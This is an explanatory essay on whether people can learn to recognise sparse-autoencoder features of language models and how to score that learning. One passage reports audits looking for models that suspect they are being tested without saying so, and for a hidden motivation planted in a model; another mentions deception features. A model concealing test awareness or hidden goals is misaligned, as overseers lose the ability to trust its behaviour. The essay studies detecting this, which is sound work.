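# Can people learn to recognise the features that language models use, and how should learnability be measured?

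## What does it mean to learn a feature that a language model uses?

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. To get from the words it receives to the words it produces, the model computes long lists of numbers, which researchers call its activations. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what those numbers stand for. Much of its output consists of short English labels for patterns in the numbers, such as "legal language" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". A further question is whether someone who studies such a label can then spot the same thing in text they have never seen. Asking this properly requires knowing what the labels describe.

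### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A single neuron, which is one number in the list, usually doesn't have one clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a tiny language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over many neurons. A property represented this way is a feature, and researchers usually identify it with a direction in the space of activations.

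To find these directions, Bricken and colleagues trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. The SAE has to rewrite each list of activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, each f(x) is a number that gives how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises a poor copy of x, and it also penalises large values of f. The second penalty pushes most of the f's to zero, so that only a few entries from a large dictionary account for any one point in a text. An entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and it is the usual candidate for a feature. (The vocabulary is a little unfortunate here. A model's "activations" are the raw list x, while a feature's "activation" is the single number f(x).)

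In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token (a word or piece of a word). The copy captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionary missed up to 35%.

A feature in the tiny model that responds to Arabic script shows the difficulties a learner would face. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. In a random sample, Bricken and colleagues also found five cases of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, on which the feature failed to activate. A different feature activated in exactly those places.

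Suppose a person reads the explanation "Arabic script" and tries to spot this feature in new text. They will do far better than chance, but they will wrongly identify some instances of "al-" and miss the weak activations on text that isn't Arabic. The person already had the concept, and the feature differs slightly from it. This is also an easy case, since Bricken and colleagues picked the feature because a simple rule about characters can check it.

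### Where the explanations come from

Nobody writes 34 million descriptions by hand, so the standard method is to have another language model write them. Researchers run a large body of text through the model under study, collect the passages on which a feature activates most strongly, and prompt the second model to describe what the passages share. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces this method to a 2023 project that used GPT-4 to label every neuron of an older model. In the paper's schematic example, the passages concern childhood memories, an appreciation of science and the rewards of a career, and the resulting explanation is "Personal experiences or opinions".

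That phrase fits an enormous amount of text, much of which might not activate the feature, and Feldhus and Kopf note that descriptions are often too broad. They can also be too narrow. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) collected the five passages that activated each feature most strongly and found that they were often so alike that the explaining model focused on their literal wording. The paper therefore added evidence about which words the feature makes more or less likely in the output, and allowed the answer "Uninterpretable".

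Papers differ in how much of a feature's activation range they show to the model that describes it. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), GPT-5 labelled each feature from the fifteen responses that activated it most. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range. A different model then predicts, from the description alone, whether the feature is active in unseen excerpts, including some where a similar feature is active instead.

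The choice matters because strong and weak activations can differ in subject. Templeton and colleagues report that the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature are essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the feature's name, arguing that most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. Bricken and colleagues have a partial answer, that large activations affect the model's output more, so getting those right matters most. Both points seem correct. A learner tested only on strong activations could appear to know the feature well but do badly on an ordinary sample of the text that activates it.

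A newer method does not use example passages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to turn a list of activations into a few paragraphs of text, and another copy to rebuild the activations from that text. The training rewards more accurate rebuilding. The text is easy to read, but it describes the model's state at one point in one document, so it is more like a commentary than a definition that a reader could apply to other documents.

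A text explanation of an activation can also be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some explanations made plainly untrue claims about the input, though usually on the right theme. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continues under the original recipe, the explanations become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also include more unsupported detail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a text may hold enough information to rebuild an activation without describing what the activation does.

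### Encoded is weaker than used

All of these methods start from what the activations contain, which does not establish whether the model *uses* a feature. An SAE learns from activations alone, so, as Bricken and colleagues point out, its features could in principle reflect patterns in the training text that play no part in the model's output. Finding out whether the model uses a feature requires intervening on it, because observing when it activates is not enough.

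The simplest intervention is ablation, which means setting the feature to zero, changing nothing else, and letting the model continue. When Bricken and colleagues did this to the Arabic feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. Researchers can also increase a feature's activation. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a demonstration in which engineers turned up the bridge feature and Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge. Ablation is better evidence of how the model normally works, because forcing a feature to an unusual level shows only that it *can* affect the output.

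Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, ran the ablation test on a larger scale, in two open models. They took features whose weights pointed to a coherent cluster of output words, removed each in turn, and compared the effect with that of removing a feature of matched size that lacked such a cluster. In 88 to 100% of the pairs, removing the feature with the cluster changed the model's score for the associated word more. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 points, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched features. The gap is large, but they had selected features with a predicted effect and tested each on the text that activated it most. The result gives good reason to think that many features affect the model's output, but it doesn't justify assuming that any particular feature does.

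Even a feature that passes the test may play a different role in the model than its label suggests. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and deception, and warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A person could learn to recognise such a feature perfectly without knowing whether the model deceives anyone.

### Four things a learner might be able to do

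"Learning a feature" can mean several things, and a person can learn a feature in one sense but not in another. The most basic sense is recognition, which means being able to tell whether the feature is active in a text one has not seen before. Researchers call a test of this a detection task.

Naming a feature means producing a word or phrase for it. Anyone who reads five passages about the Golden Gate Bridge can name that feature, but may still misjudge most of its weaker activations. It also seems possible for a person to sort passages correctly without being able to say what they are basing their decisions on.

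Prediction requires a person to say what the model will output or how it will behave, which researchers call forward simulation. Liu and Deng argue that even an accurate description based on the passages that activate a feature cannot specify how the model's computation changes when the feature is switched on or off. Their measurements support this for one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B. Many features in its early layers correspond to particular input words and almost none to particular output words, while in its late layers the pattern reverses. Someone could recognise one of the early-layer features every time without being able to guess what the model does with it.

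Last, a person might use the feature in their own work. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) taught chess grandmasters ideas from the program AlphaZero. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, they define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task, and they give the example of a beak, which a person who understands the concept can use to identify birds. Similarly, a programmer who had learned a model's feature for insecure code might review code better without the model.

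Recognition is the most important ability here, because the others are of little use without it. Training people to recognise a feature is useful even though an SAE shows exactly when the feature is active, because the SAE outputs only a number. If readers can't tell which texts fit the feature's description, they don't know what a rise in that number means, which makes it a poor safeguard.

Companies already rely on such readings. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers used generated explanations in the pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, partly to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. The same post acknowledges that trained researchers must carefully interpret the output of older tools such as SAEs. It also reports that AI agents acting as auditors uncovered a hidden motivation planted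 in a model 12 to 15% of the time with the new explanations, and less than 3% of the time without them. This result does not show whether the explanations would help a human reader.

### What the learner starts with

How much a person has to learn depends on which concepts they already have. In a 2022 keynote, summarised in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures this as two overlapping circles. Circle H contains what humans can represent, and circle M contains what machines can represent. The part of M outside H, written M − H, contains machine-unique concepts, which a model represents and people do not yet have. Kim's standard example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators found the move very strange.

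The tiny model has a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as long runs of letters and digits. A programmer already has the concept and a word for it. Told "base64", they may go from guessing to near-perfect recognition in a second, having learned only which of their own concepts the feature matches. An office worker may have noticed such gibberish in broken emails and be able to pick it out, but have no word for it. The explanation "base64" is useless to them, but two examples would probably be enough. Someone without the concept has to build it. If learnability is how far and how fast a given kind of teaching improves recognition, the programmer will score highest even though they learn the least in the everyday sense.

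The line between lacking a word and lacking a concept is blurry. In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) describes the Korean notion of *jeong*, an attachment between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. English speakers have surely felt something like it, but Kim says she would have to explain a lot about Korean culture before they truly understood it, which suggests that they lack more than a word.

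Even when people have both a concept and a word for it, the concept may not match the model's. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even the concepts people and models seem to share would turn out to differ on careful inspection. They cite a "sentiment neuron" that tracked positive and negative feeling in text reasonably well, and warn that people may assume a match because the label is familiar. They would rather coin new words for machine concepts. The Arabic feature's gap at "al-" slightly supports their view.

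Nobody knows how much lies in M − H. Kim suspects that the machine behaviour people fail to anticipate probably comes from there, which would make it the most important region for safety, but she has not measured this. Hewitt and colleagues consider the hope that the two circles will merge as models improve, but they argue that machines which surpass people should widen the gap, since people by definition do not yet know how to do what only the machines can do. This argument is persuasive for Go and chess, but less clearly so for ordinary text, where the best-documented features concern scripts, places and topics that many people know well.

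H also differs from person to person. Schut and colleagues chose world-class players partly because they might just be able to grasp ideas that most people could not. The base64 feature, for example, is familiar to a programmer but new to a child. So any claim that people have *learned* a feature needs a record of what those same people could recognise before they were taught.

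## How well do people recognise model features without being taught?

Most human judgements of model features come from research checking whether a method for extracting features finds ones that make sense to people. This research was not designed to measure how well people recognise features before being taught, but it is still the best guide to that. There is little such evidence for language models, and the judges are often the researchers themselves. The large experiments, with hundreds of paid participants, were on models that process images.

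### Ratings came first

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tested whether the features of their tiny language model made more sense than its neurons. They split each activation range into 11 equal intervals, so that weak activations would count as well as strong ones. One of them, Adam Jermyn, then scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He rated how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the output words that the feature or neuron favoured. The median score for features was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, which meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis.

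Later projects used more raters. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had five people rate features from one model and seven rate features from another, 342 features in all. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters compared three SAE designs and found them about equally interpretable.

These are ratings, which are easier to give than correct predictions. A rater sees the passages with their activations and decides whether they form a pattern, whereas someone taking a recognition test has to predict the activations from the passages alone.

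Researchers often make the problem worse by showing raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most and asking whether the explanation fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that the explanation covers. By that standard, "English text" would be a perfect explanation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature if all its top passages happened to be in English, since raters never see the English text that leaves the feature inactive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) designed a test for image models that estimates how well an explanation fits across all inputs. To account for careless or mistaken raters, they combined several ratings using a statistical method that cut the number of ratings needed roughly fivefold.

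### Judging new text from an explanation

The detection task is the most direct test of what a person can do with an explanation. The person reads an explanation, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge", then an excerpt, such as "By the time we reached Marin, fog had hidden both towers", and says whether any word in the excerpt activates the feature. The SAE provides the correct answer. If half of the excerpts activate the feature, guessing gives 50% accuracy. In ordinary text almost none do, so someone who always answers "no" would be right nearly every time. An accuracy score therefore means little unless we know what share of the excerpts activate the feature.

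A person may give a wrong answer in this task because they misread a good explanation, because the explanation is too broad, or because the feature follows no pattern that anyone could put into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object to explanation-based scoring because it mixes the quality of the explanation with the quality of the feature. A test of whether explanations help readers has to include the explanation, but no one can tell from a low score what to fix.

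Few people have taken a detection test on a language model's features. In *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators explained 30 latents of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and then predicted whether each latent would be active in further cases, making 450 predictions each. Their predictions matched those of the language model GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time. This figure measures agreement, not accuracy, and two judges who say "no" to most excerpts will often agree regardless of what they have understood. The annotators also worked out the explanations themselves, so the result doesn't show how well a newcomer would do with someone else's explanation.

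The length of the excerpt matters too. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave five PhD students a tool for exploring the features of a model that sorts news articles by topic. The tool showed short snippets around each activating word, and the students often asked for the whole article. If a user copied a snippet into the tool's test box, the feature could activate differently than in the article, because words outside the snippet had contributed. A person who understands a feature can therefore fail to recognise it in a short excerpt because the evidence is missing.

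A person can also answer a detection question correctly because of the wrong word. They might say "yes" to the Marin excerpt because of "fog" when the feature responds to "towers". A token-level version, which researchers call fuzzing, avoids this problem by highlighting a word and asking whether the feature is active on *that* word. In "The ferry passed under the Golden Gate Bridge at noon", the answer should be yes for "Bridge" and no for "noon". With equal numbers of each, guessing again gives 50%. However, the highlight makes the task easier, so a person who does well with it may still miss the word when reading without it.

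In a stricter version, forward simulation of the activation, people predict how strongly the feature activates at each point. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values, so guessing gives about zero. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to images in a survey that began with 21 participants. They described two features and then predicted their activations on patches of new images. Two features are too few to show how well people do in general. Such tests are still worth running, because in the same work the usual automatic measures of an SAE's quality, such as how sparse its activations are, did not correlate with one another or with a prediction score that used a language model as the judge.

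### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose removed the explanation. In their intruder task, the judge sees five excerpts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature, and the judge has to pick out the fifth, the intruder, which activates a different feature instead. If four excerpts come from contracts and one comes from a recipe, the recipe is the intruder. Guessing is right 20% of the time. The task highlights the activating words, and a similar number of random words in the intruder, so that the highlighting doesn't reveal the answer. All four activating excerpts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so that strong and weak activations can be compared.

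Paulo and Belrose were the human judges themselves, working through 56 latents from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a tiny model by current standards. They usually saw 10 to 20 sets of excerpts for each latent. Their average accuracy was 65%, rising to 78% for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. They were less accurate on weak activations, but still well above chance.

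Correcting for guessing helps when comparing 65% with a score from a task that has a different chance level. If a judge either sees the answer or picks one of five at random, 65% correct means seeing the answer about 56% of the time. The figures for single latents are much less certain than the average. A judge whose true accuracy on a latent is 65% will, over ten sets, score below 50% or above 80% about 18% of the time by luck.

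The paper also compared human accuracy with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the 56 latents, the two had a rank correlation of 0.85, so people and the model did well on mostly the same latents. The humans generally scored higher, which Paulo and Belrose take as a sign that the model wasn't picking up convoluted patterns that people can't see. On a smaller set of 40 latents, with only three to five sets of excerpts each, the two human judges correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude correlated at 0.86 with one and 0.69 with the other. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from two experts in interpretability, and it is unknown whether other readers would find the same latents easy.

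A judge can also score well on the intruder task without knowing exactly what activates the feature, because they only have to find some difference between the four texts that activate it and the fifth that doesn't. Suppose a feature activates only on the word "shall" in contracts, and the intruder is a recipe. Someone who notices only that the other texts are contracts will pick out the recipe, but will wrongly expect the feature to activate on every contract sentence without "shall".

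The correlations between tasks fit this concern. Human accuracy on the intruder task correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores but at only 0.50 with detection scores. The fuzzing and detection scores came from a language model that was given explanations of the features. So a judge cannot always detect a feature from its description, even when the feature's examples clearly belong together. The gap may come partly from bad descriptions and partly from differences between human and machine judges. Either way, an intruder score is a poor substitute for a detection score as a measure of what an explanation can teach.

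### Matching images to examples

For image models, the standard test has been two-way matching, which Borowski and colleagues introduced in 2021. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used it in a much larger experiment. The right side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate a unit of the network, and the left side shows nine that barely activate it. Two new images appear in the middle, and the participant picks the one that belongs with those on the right, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. If the images on the right all contain stripes, and the choice is between a zebra and a lake, the answer is the zebra.

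The experiment tested more than 1,900 crowd workers on 767 units in nine models. When the examples were real photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and the newer, larger models were no easier than one from almost a decade earlier. But these were the easiest cases, since the two new images came from the extreme ends of the unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two models with images from the 99th percentile, which is still a very strong activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and units that had been easy at the extremes were not reliably easy in this version.

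Matching also lets people succeed without noticing the feature. If a unit detects fish scales, the images on the right will show fish and those on the left might show dogs. A participant can then match a fish to the other fish without thinking about scales. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tried to prevent this by choosing images for the left side from the same categories as those on the right, but they report that they only partly succeeded.

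Their main question was whether people find directions from a learned dictionary easier to recognise than single neurons. The dictionary came from non-negative matrix factorisation, a relative of the SAE. In total, 481 people gave 16,835 responses about two older image models, ResNet50 and VGG16. Each person saw either neurons or dictionary directions. Without the control for categories, participants were right 83.5% of the time for ResNet50's dictionary directions and 78.8% for its neurons. With the control, the figures were 85.1% and 76.2%, a wider gap. For VGG16 with the control, they were 81.5% and 77.1%. All three differences were statistically significant, and the dictionary's advantage was larger in deeper layers.

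The dictionary helped by four to nine percentage points, a modest gain compared with the contrast in Jermyn's ratings, where the median neuron scored zero. The studies used different kinds of model, but the task probably explains some of the difference, because someone who has no idea what a neuron responds to can still rule out the image that looks wrong.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much elimination contributes to people's scores. They replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about what it responds to. If matching required knowledge of the unit, people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a second model, ViT-B/32. The true baseline is therefore higher than 50% and differs between models. Zimmermann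 and colleagues reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but subtracting each model's baseline reverses that order.

### Pointing to a feature and naming it

The 2026 study therefore dropped the choice between two images. It used SAE features from six vision transformers, a common type of image model. Participants first saw the nine images that activated a feature most strongly, heatmaps of where it activated in each, and a synthetic image made to activate it strongly. In one experiment, they then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new image. If the examples highlighted dogs' ears, for instance, they would look for an ear. Colin and colleagues call the result localizability. In the other experiment, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence in it. About 440 people took part, and the analysis kept 13,400 responses from the 377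 who passed the quality checks.

The scoring of clicks needs some care, because some features cover most of an image and others a tiny part. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels that are no brighter than the clicked point, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average brightness. The score s is then:

s = 0.5 · p/m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

If m is 0.70 and the click lands on a point with p = 0.94, the score is 0.90. A click on a point of average brightness always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance, although random clicks would average 0.75 − m/2, or 0.40 in this example. People don't click at random, however, and someone who always clicked the most prominent object might score above 0.5 without understanding the feature. The heatmap is also an estimate of where the feature activates, but the models ranked in broadly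 the same order when Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with a different method.

The written descriptions received two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and the feature's top images, as measured by a model that compares text with pictures. Chance plausibility is 0.19, the average for descriptions paired with images of other features. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives localizability on a scale of 0 to 100.

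| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The first two models learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which researchers train on broad data for many uses. All four scored 6 to 15 points lower on localizability than ViT-B, which is the same size but learned from labelled photographs. They also scored lower than ViT-B on both measures of naming.

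Participants' confidence was a poor measure of how well they understood features. They were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 came last on localizability and agreement. Only asking them whether they understood a feature would have led to the wrong conclusion about that model.

One explanation the paper offers for the gap is that foundation models develop "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but make little sense to people. These would belong in Kim's region of machine-unique concepts. The data also support a simpler explanation. Features that activated in a small, well-defined part of the image were easier to locate and name, and foundation models tend to have more diffuse features. If a feature activates across half of a street scene, people can't tell from the examples whether it represents the road, the weather or the mood. They might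 already have the right concept and still not recognise that the feature represents it.

This second explanation rests on only six models. Two of the three measures are also weaker evidence, because the click scores and the image crops used for plausibility depend on the same heatmaps used to measure how concentrated a feature is. Agreement between descriptions avoids this overlap, and its correlation with concentration was 0.82, which is only just significant with so few models.

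It is also unclear how far these results apply to text. People can see at a glance where a feature appears in an image, while a feature for legal language or flattery may depend on a whole paragraph. Participants also learned about the features from pictures, so these experiments did not test explanations in words.

### Why these scores do not measure learning

The image experiments were set up to prevent people from getting better at recognising a particular feature. Zimmermann and colleagues never showed a participant the same unit twice within a task. They also barred people from taking part more than once, because learning would have biased the results, and discarded more than 10,000 responses for that reason alone. Participants got practice trials and feedback on every answer, but each question was about a different unit, so they learned how to do the task rather than how to recognise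 a particular unit. In the 2024 study by Colin and colleagues, each of the 40 main trials also used a new unit.

Paulo and Belrose, by contrast, returned to the same latents many times. A human judge, unlike a language model starting afresh, would remember earlier sets, so they mixed up the order to limit the effect. Comparing each latent's first few sets with its last few might have shown whether the judge learned the feature over time, but their published accuracies average over all the sets.

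The test with uninformative images comes closest to measuring what people gain from examples. People matched ResNet-50's units 60% of the time when the examples gave them almost no information, and 83% of the time in the original experiment. The 23-point difference is a rough estimate of how much nine good examples help. But the two results come from different groups of people, and every participant answered with the examples on the screen, so neither experiment tested whether people could recognise the unit afterwards without them.

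A one-off score measures how legible a feature is now, to a particular group of people with particular materials. It does not measure learning, because it doesn't compare the same people before and after teaching. A feature that is more legible at first sight can improve less with teaching. For example, people might detect one feature 90% of the time at first sight and 91% after an hour of study, but go from 55% to 85% on another.

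## How should a person's learning of a feature be scored?

The learning gain is a person's score after teaching minus their score before it. The hard part is choosing a score that rises only when the person gets better at distinguishing texts with the feature from texts without it.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose a test has 100 texts, and the SAE shows that a feature is active in 50 of them. A "yes" to one of those 50 is a hit, and a "yes" to any of the others is a false alarm. Three simple scores follow:

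hit rate H = hits ÷ number of texts with the feature

false-alarm rate F = false alarms ÷ number of texts without the feature

accuracy = all correct answers ÷ number of texts

An invented learner takes this test, studies an explanation of the feature, and then takes a second test with new texts.

| | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (out of 50) | 30 | 42 |
| False alarms (out of 50) | 15 | 29 |
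| Hit rate | 60% | 84% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 58% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 63% |
| Discriminability d′ | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Criterion c | 0.14 | −0.60 |

A researcher who tested only texts with the feature would see the hit rate rise from 60% to 84% and report a 24-point gain. But the false-alarm rate rose by 28 points, and accuracy fell slightly. The learner says "yes" more often but is no better at recognising the feature. In *Signal Detection Theory*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Wixted (2026) calls testing only positive cases a "surprisingly common mistake". In his example, a person who studies 25 faces and then says "yes" to all 25 in a memory test may remember every face or none of them.

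Adding negative cases exposes this learner, but accuracy can still mislead. Wixted compares two people judging whether faces are old or new. One accepts 84% of the old faces and 16% of the new ones, so their accuracy is 84%. The other accepts 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones, so their accuracy is 74%. According to signal detection theory, the standard account of such judgements, they are equally good at telling the faces apart, but the second person is more willing to call a face old.

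Applied to features, the theory assumes that each text gives the reader a weaker or stronger impression that the feature is present. Texts with the feature give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader says "yes" whenever the impression passes some cut-off, the criterion. Discriminability, or d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations, and c describes where the cut-off lies:

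d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For the invented learner, d′ is 0.253 − (−0.524) = 0.78 before teaching and 0.994 − 0.202 = 0.79 after it. The value of c drops from 0.14 to −0.60, and a negative c means the learner leans towards "yes".

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives a conversion that makes d′ easier to picture. If the learner saw one text with the feature and one without it, side by side, they would pick the one with the feature in a share Φ(d′/√2) of cases, where Φ is the inverse of z. That share is 71% both before and after teaching.

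However, d′ is independent of the criterion only if the impressions from both kinds of text follow bell curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal spread particularly doubtful, and researchers cannot check it with a yes/no test. With model features, some texts activate the feature barely and others very strongly, so the impressions from these texts probably vary more than those from texts where the feature is inactive. Researchers can instead ask for confidence on a scale of, say, 1 to 6, and plot H against F for every possible cut-off. The area under that curve estimates the same share of correct side-by-side choices without assuming equal spread.

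Perfect scores also have to be adjusted before d′ is calculated, because z(100%) is infinite. A common correction counts a hit rate of 100% on n texts as (n − 0.5)/n, and a false-alarm rate of 0% as 0.5/n. Someone who makes no mistakes then gets a d′ of 3.29 on a test with 10 texts of each kind, and 4.65 on a test with 50 of each. High values of d′ are therefore comparable only between tests of the same length.

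### Allowing for how much a person could gain

A gain from 90% to 91% on one feature looks tiny next to a gain from 55% to 85% on another, but people who start at 90% have little room to improve. Education researchers have the same problem with students who already know the material. *Effectiveness of flip teaching on engineering students' performance in the physics lab* (2020) describes the most popular solution in physics education, the normalised gain that Hake developed in 1998:

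g = (after − before) ÷ (maximum − before)

The highest attainable score on a feature may be below 100%, because the feature or its explanation can make some errors unavoidable. Researchers might estimate this ceiling from how well people do after long practice with feedback. If the ceiling is 92% for both features, the one-point gain on the easy feature is half of the possible gain, so g is 1/2 = 0.50, while the 30-point gain on the hard feature gives 30/37 = 0.81. If the true ceiling is 96%, the same one-point gain gives a g of only 0.17. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) likewise concludes that g overcorrects and favours groups that start with high scores.

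A steadier approach is to place both scores on a scale from chance to the ceiling before subtracting:

rescaled score = (score − chance) ÷ (ceiling − chance)

With chance at 50% and the ceiling at 92%, the easy feature goes from 0.95 to 0.98 and the hard one from 0.12 to 0.83, for gains of 0.02 and 0.71. The size of the unit no longer depends on the starting score, and tasks with different chance levels can be compared on the same scale. But it doesn't measure how well people would have learned the easy feature if they hadn't almost known it already, so any report of the gain should also include the starting score.

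*A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* favours Cohen's d, which divides the average change by the standard deviation of the scores. This works well for comparing classes, but it makes the result depend on how similar the learners are. A ten-point gain gives a d of 1.0 if the standard deviation is 10 points and 2.0 if it is 5, so five PhD students from the same laboratory could appear to learn twice as much as a mixed group with the same gain.

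### When the feature is rare

In a typical test half of the texts have the feature, which is nothing like ordinary text. Take a much better learner, with 84% hits and 10% false alarms, and give them 10,000 texts of which 1% have the feature. They flag 84 of the 100 texts that have it. They also flag 10% of the other 9,900, which is 990 texts. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really have the feature:

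84 ÷ (84 + 990) = 7.8%

More than 90% of their alarms are false, even though their d′ is 2.28. To reach 50% precision at the same hit rate, they would have to cut their false-alarm rate to about 0.85%, which requires a d′ of about 3.4.

Many features are far rarer than this. Figures from Templeton and colleagues imply that the average entry in their largest dictionary was active on fewer than one token in 100,000. A test at that frequency would need an enormous number of texts to include even a few positive cases. It is more practical to test people on plenty of positive and negative texts, then calculate their precision at the feature's frequency in the setting where they will work. Even this requires many negative texts. With only 50, a single false alarm gives a rate of 2%, and someone with none could still have a true rate as high as 6%. The calculation also assumes that people keep the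 same criterion outside the test, but someone who knows that a feature is rare will probably say "yes" less often.

### Near misses and new topics

The choice of negative texts affects the score as much as their number does. A learner studying the feature for "shall" in contracts might notice only that the texts are contracts. If the negative texts are recipes and football reports, this learner might get 95% hits and 2% false alarms, for a d′ of 3.7. If the negative texts are contract sentences without "shall", the false alarm rate will also be around 95%, and d′ will be about 0.

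Near misses, which resemble texts that activate the feature but don't activate it, show what the learner has overlooked. Unrelated texts show whether the learner can find the feature in ordinary reading. A test should include both and score them separately. The most precise near misses are edited copies of texts that activate the feature, such as the same clause with "will" in place of "shall". Researchers have to run each edited text through the model, because an edit that looks decisive to a person may leave the feature active.

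Positive texts raise a similar problem. If the examples for a flattery feature are all emails to managers, and most contain the word "brilliant", the learner may have learned to recognise flattery, office emails or the word "brilliant". Testing with more emails of the same kind won't show which. Flattery in love letters and product reviews would test whether the learning transfers to new topics, and flattering emails in plainer words would test whether it transfers to new wording. Changing one thing at a time makes it possible to tell why a score drops.

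The correct answers must again come from the model. If the feature is inactive on a flattering love letter, a learner who says "yes" has applied the idea of flattery correctly but misjudged the feature. Their answer counts as a false alarm, though the error may be due more to the feature than to the learner.

### Taking the explanation away

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) developed a way of scoring how much explanations teach people. They tested 1,150 people on models that sort images into two classes. The participants predicted the model's output rather than recognising a feature, but the same scoring would work for either.

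Participants first saw five images with the model's answers. Some groups also saw heatmaps marking the regions that had most influenced each answer. Everyone then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without heatmaps. They went through this cycle three times, so they had seen 15 examples by the end. A baseline group saw the same images and answers but never any heatmaps. After K examples, the score for a type of heatmap is:

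Utility-K = accuracy of people taught with explanations ÷ accuracy of people taught without them

A value above 1 means the explanations helped. Colin and colleagues define the overall utility as the area under the curve of these values, and their published figures match the plain average over the three sessions.

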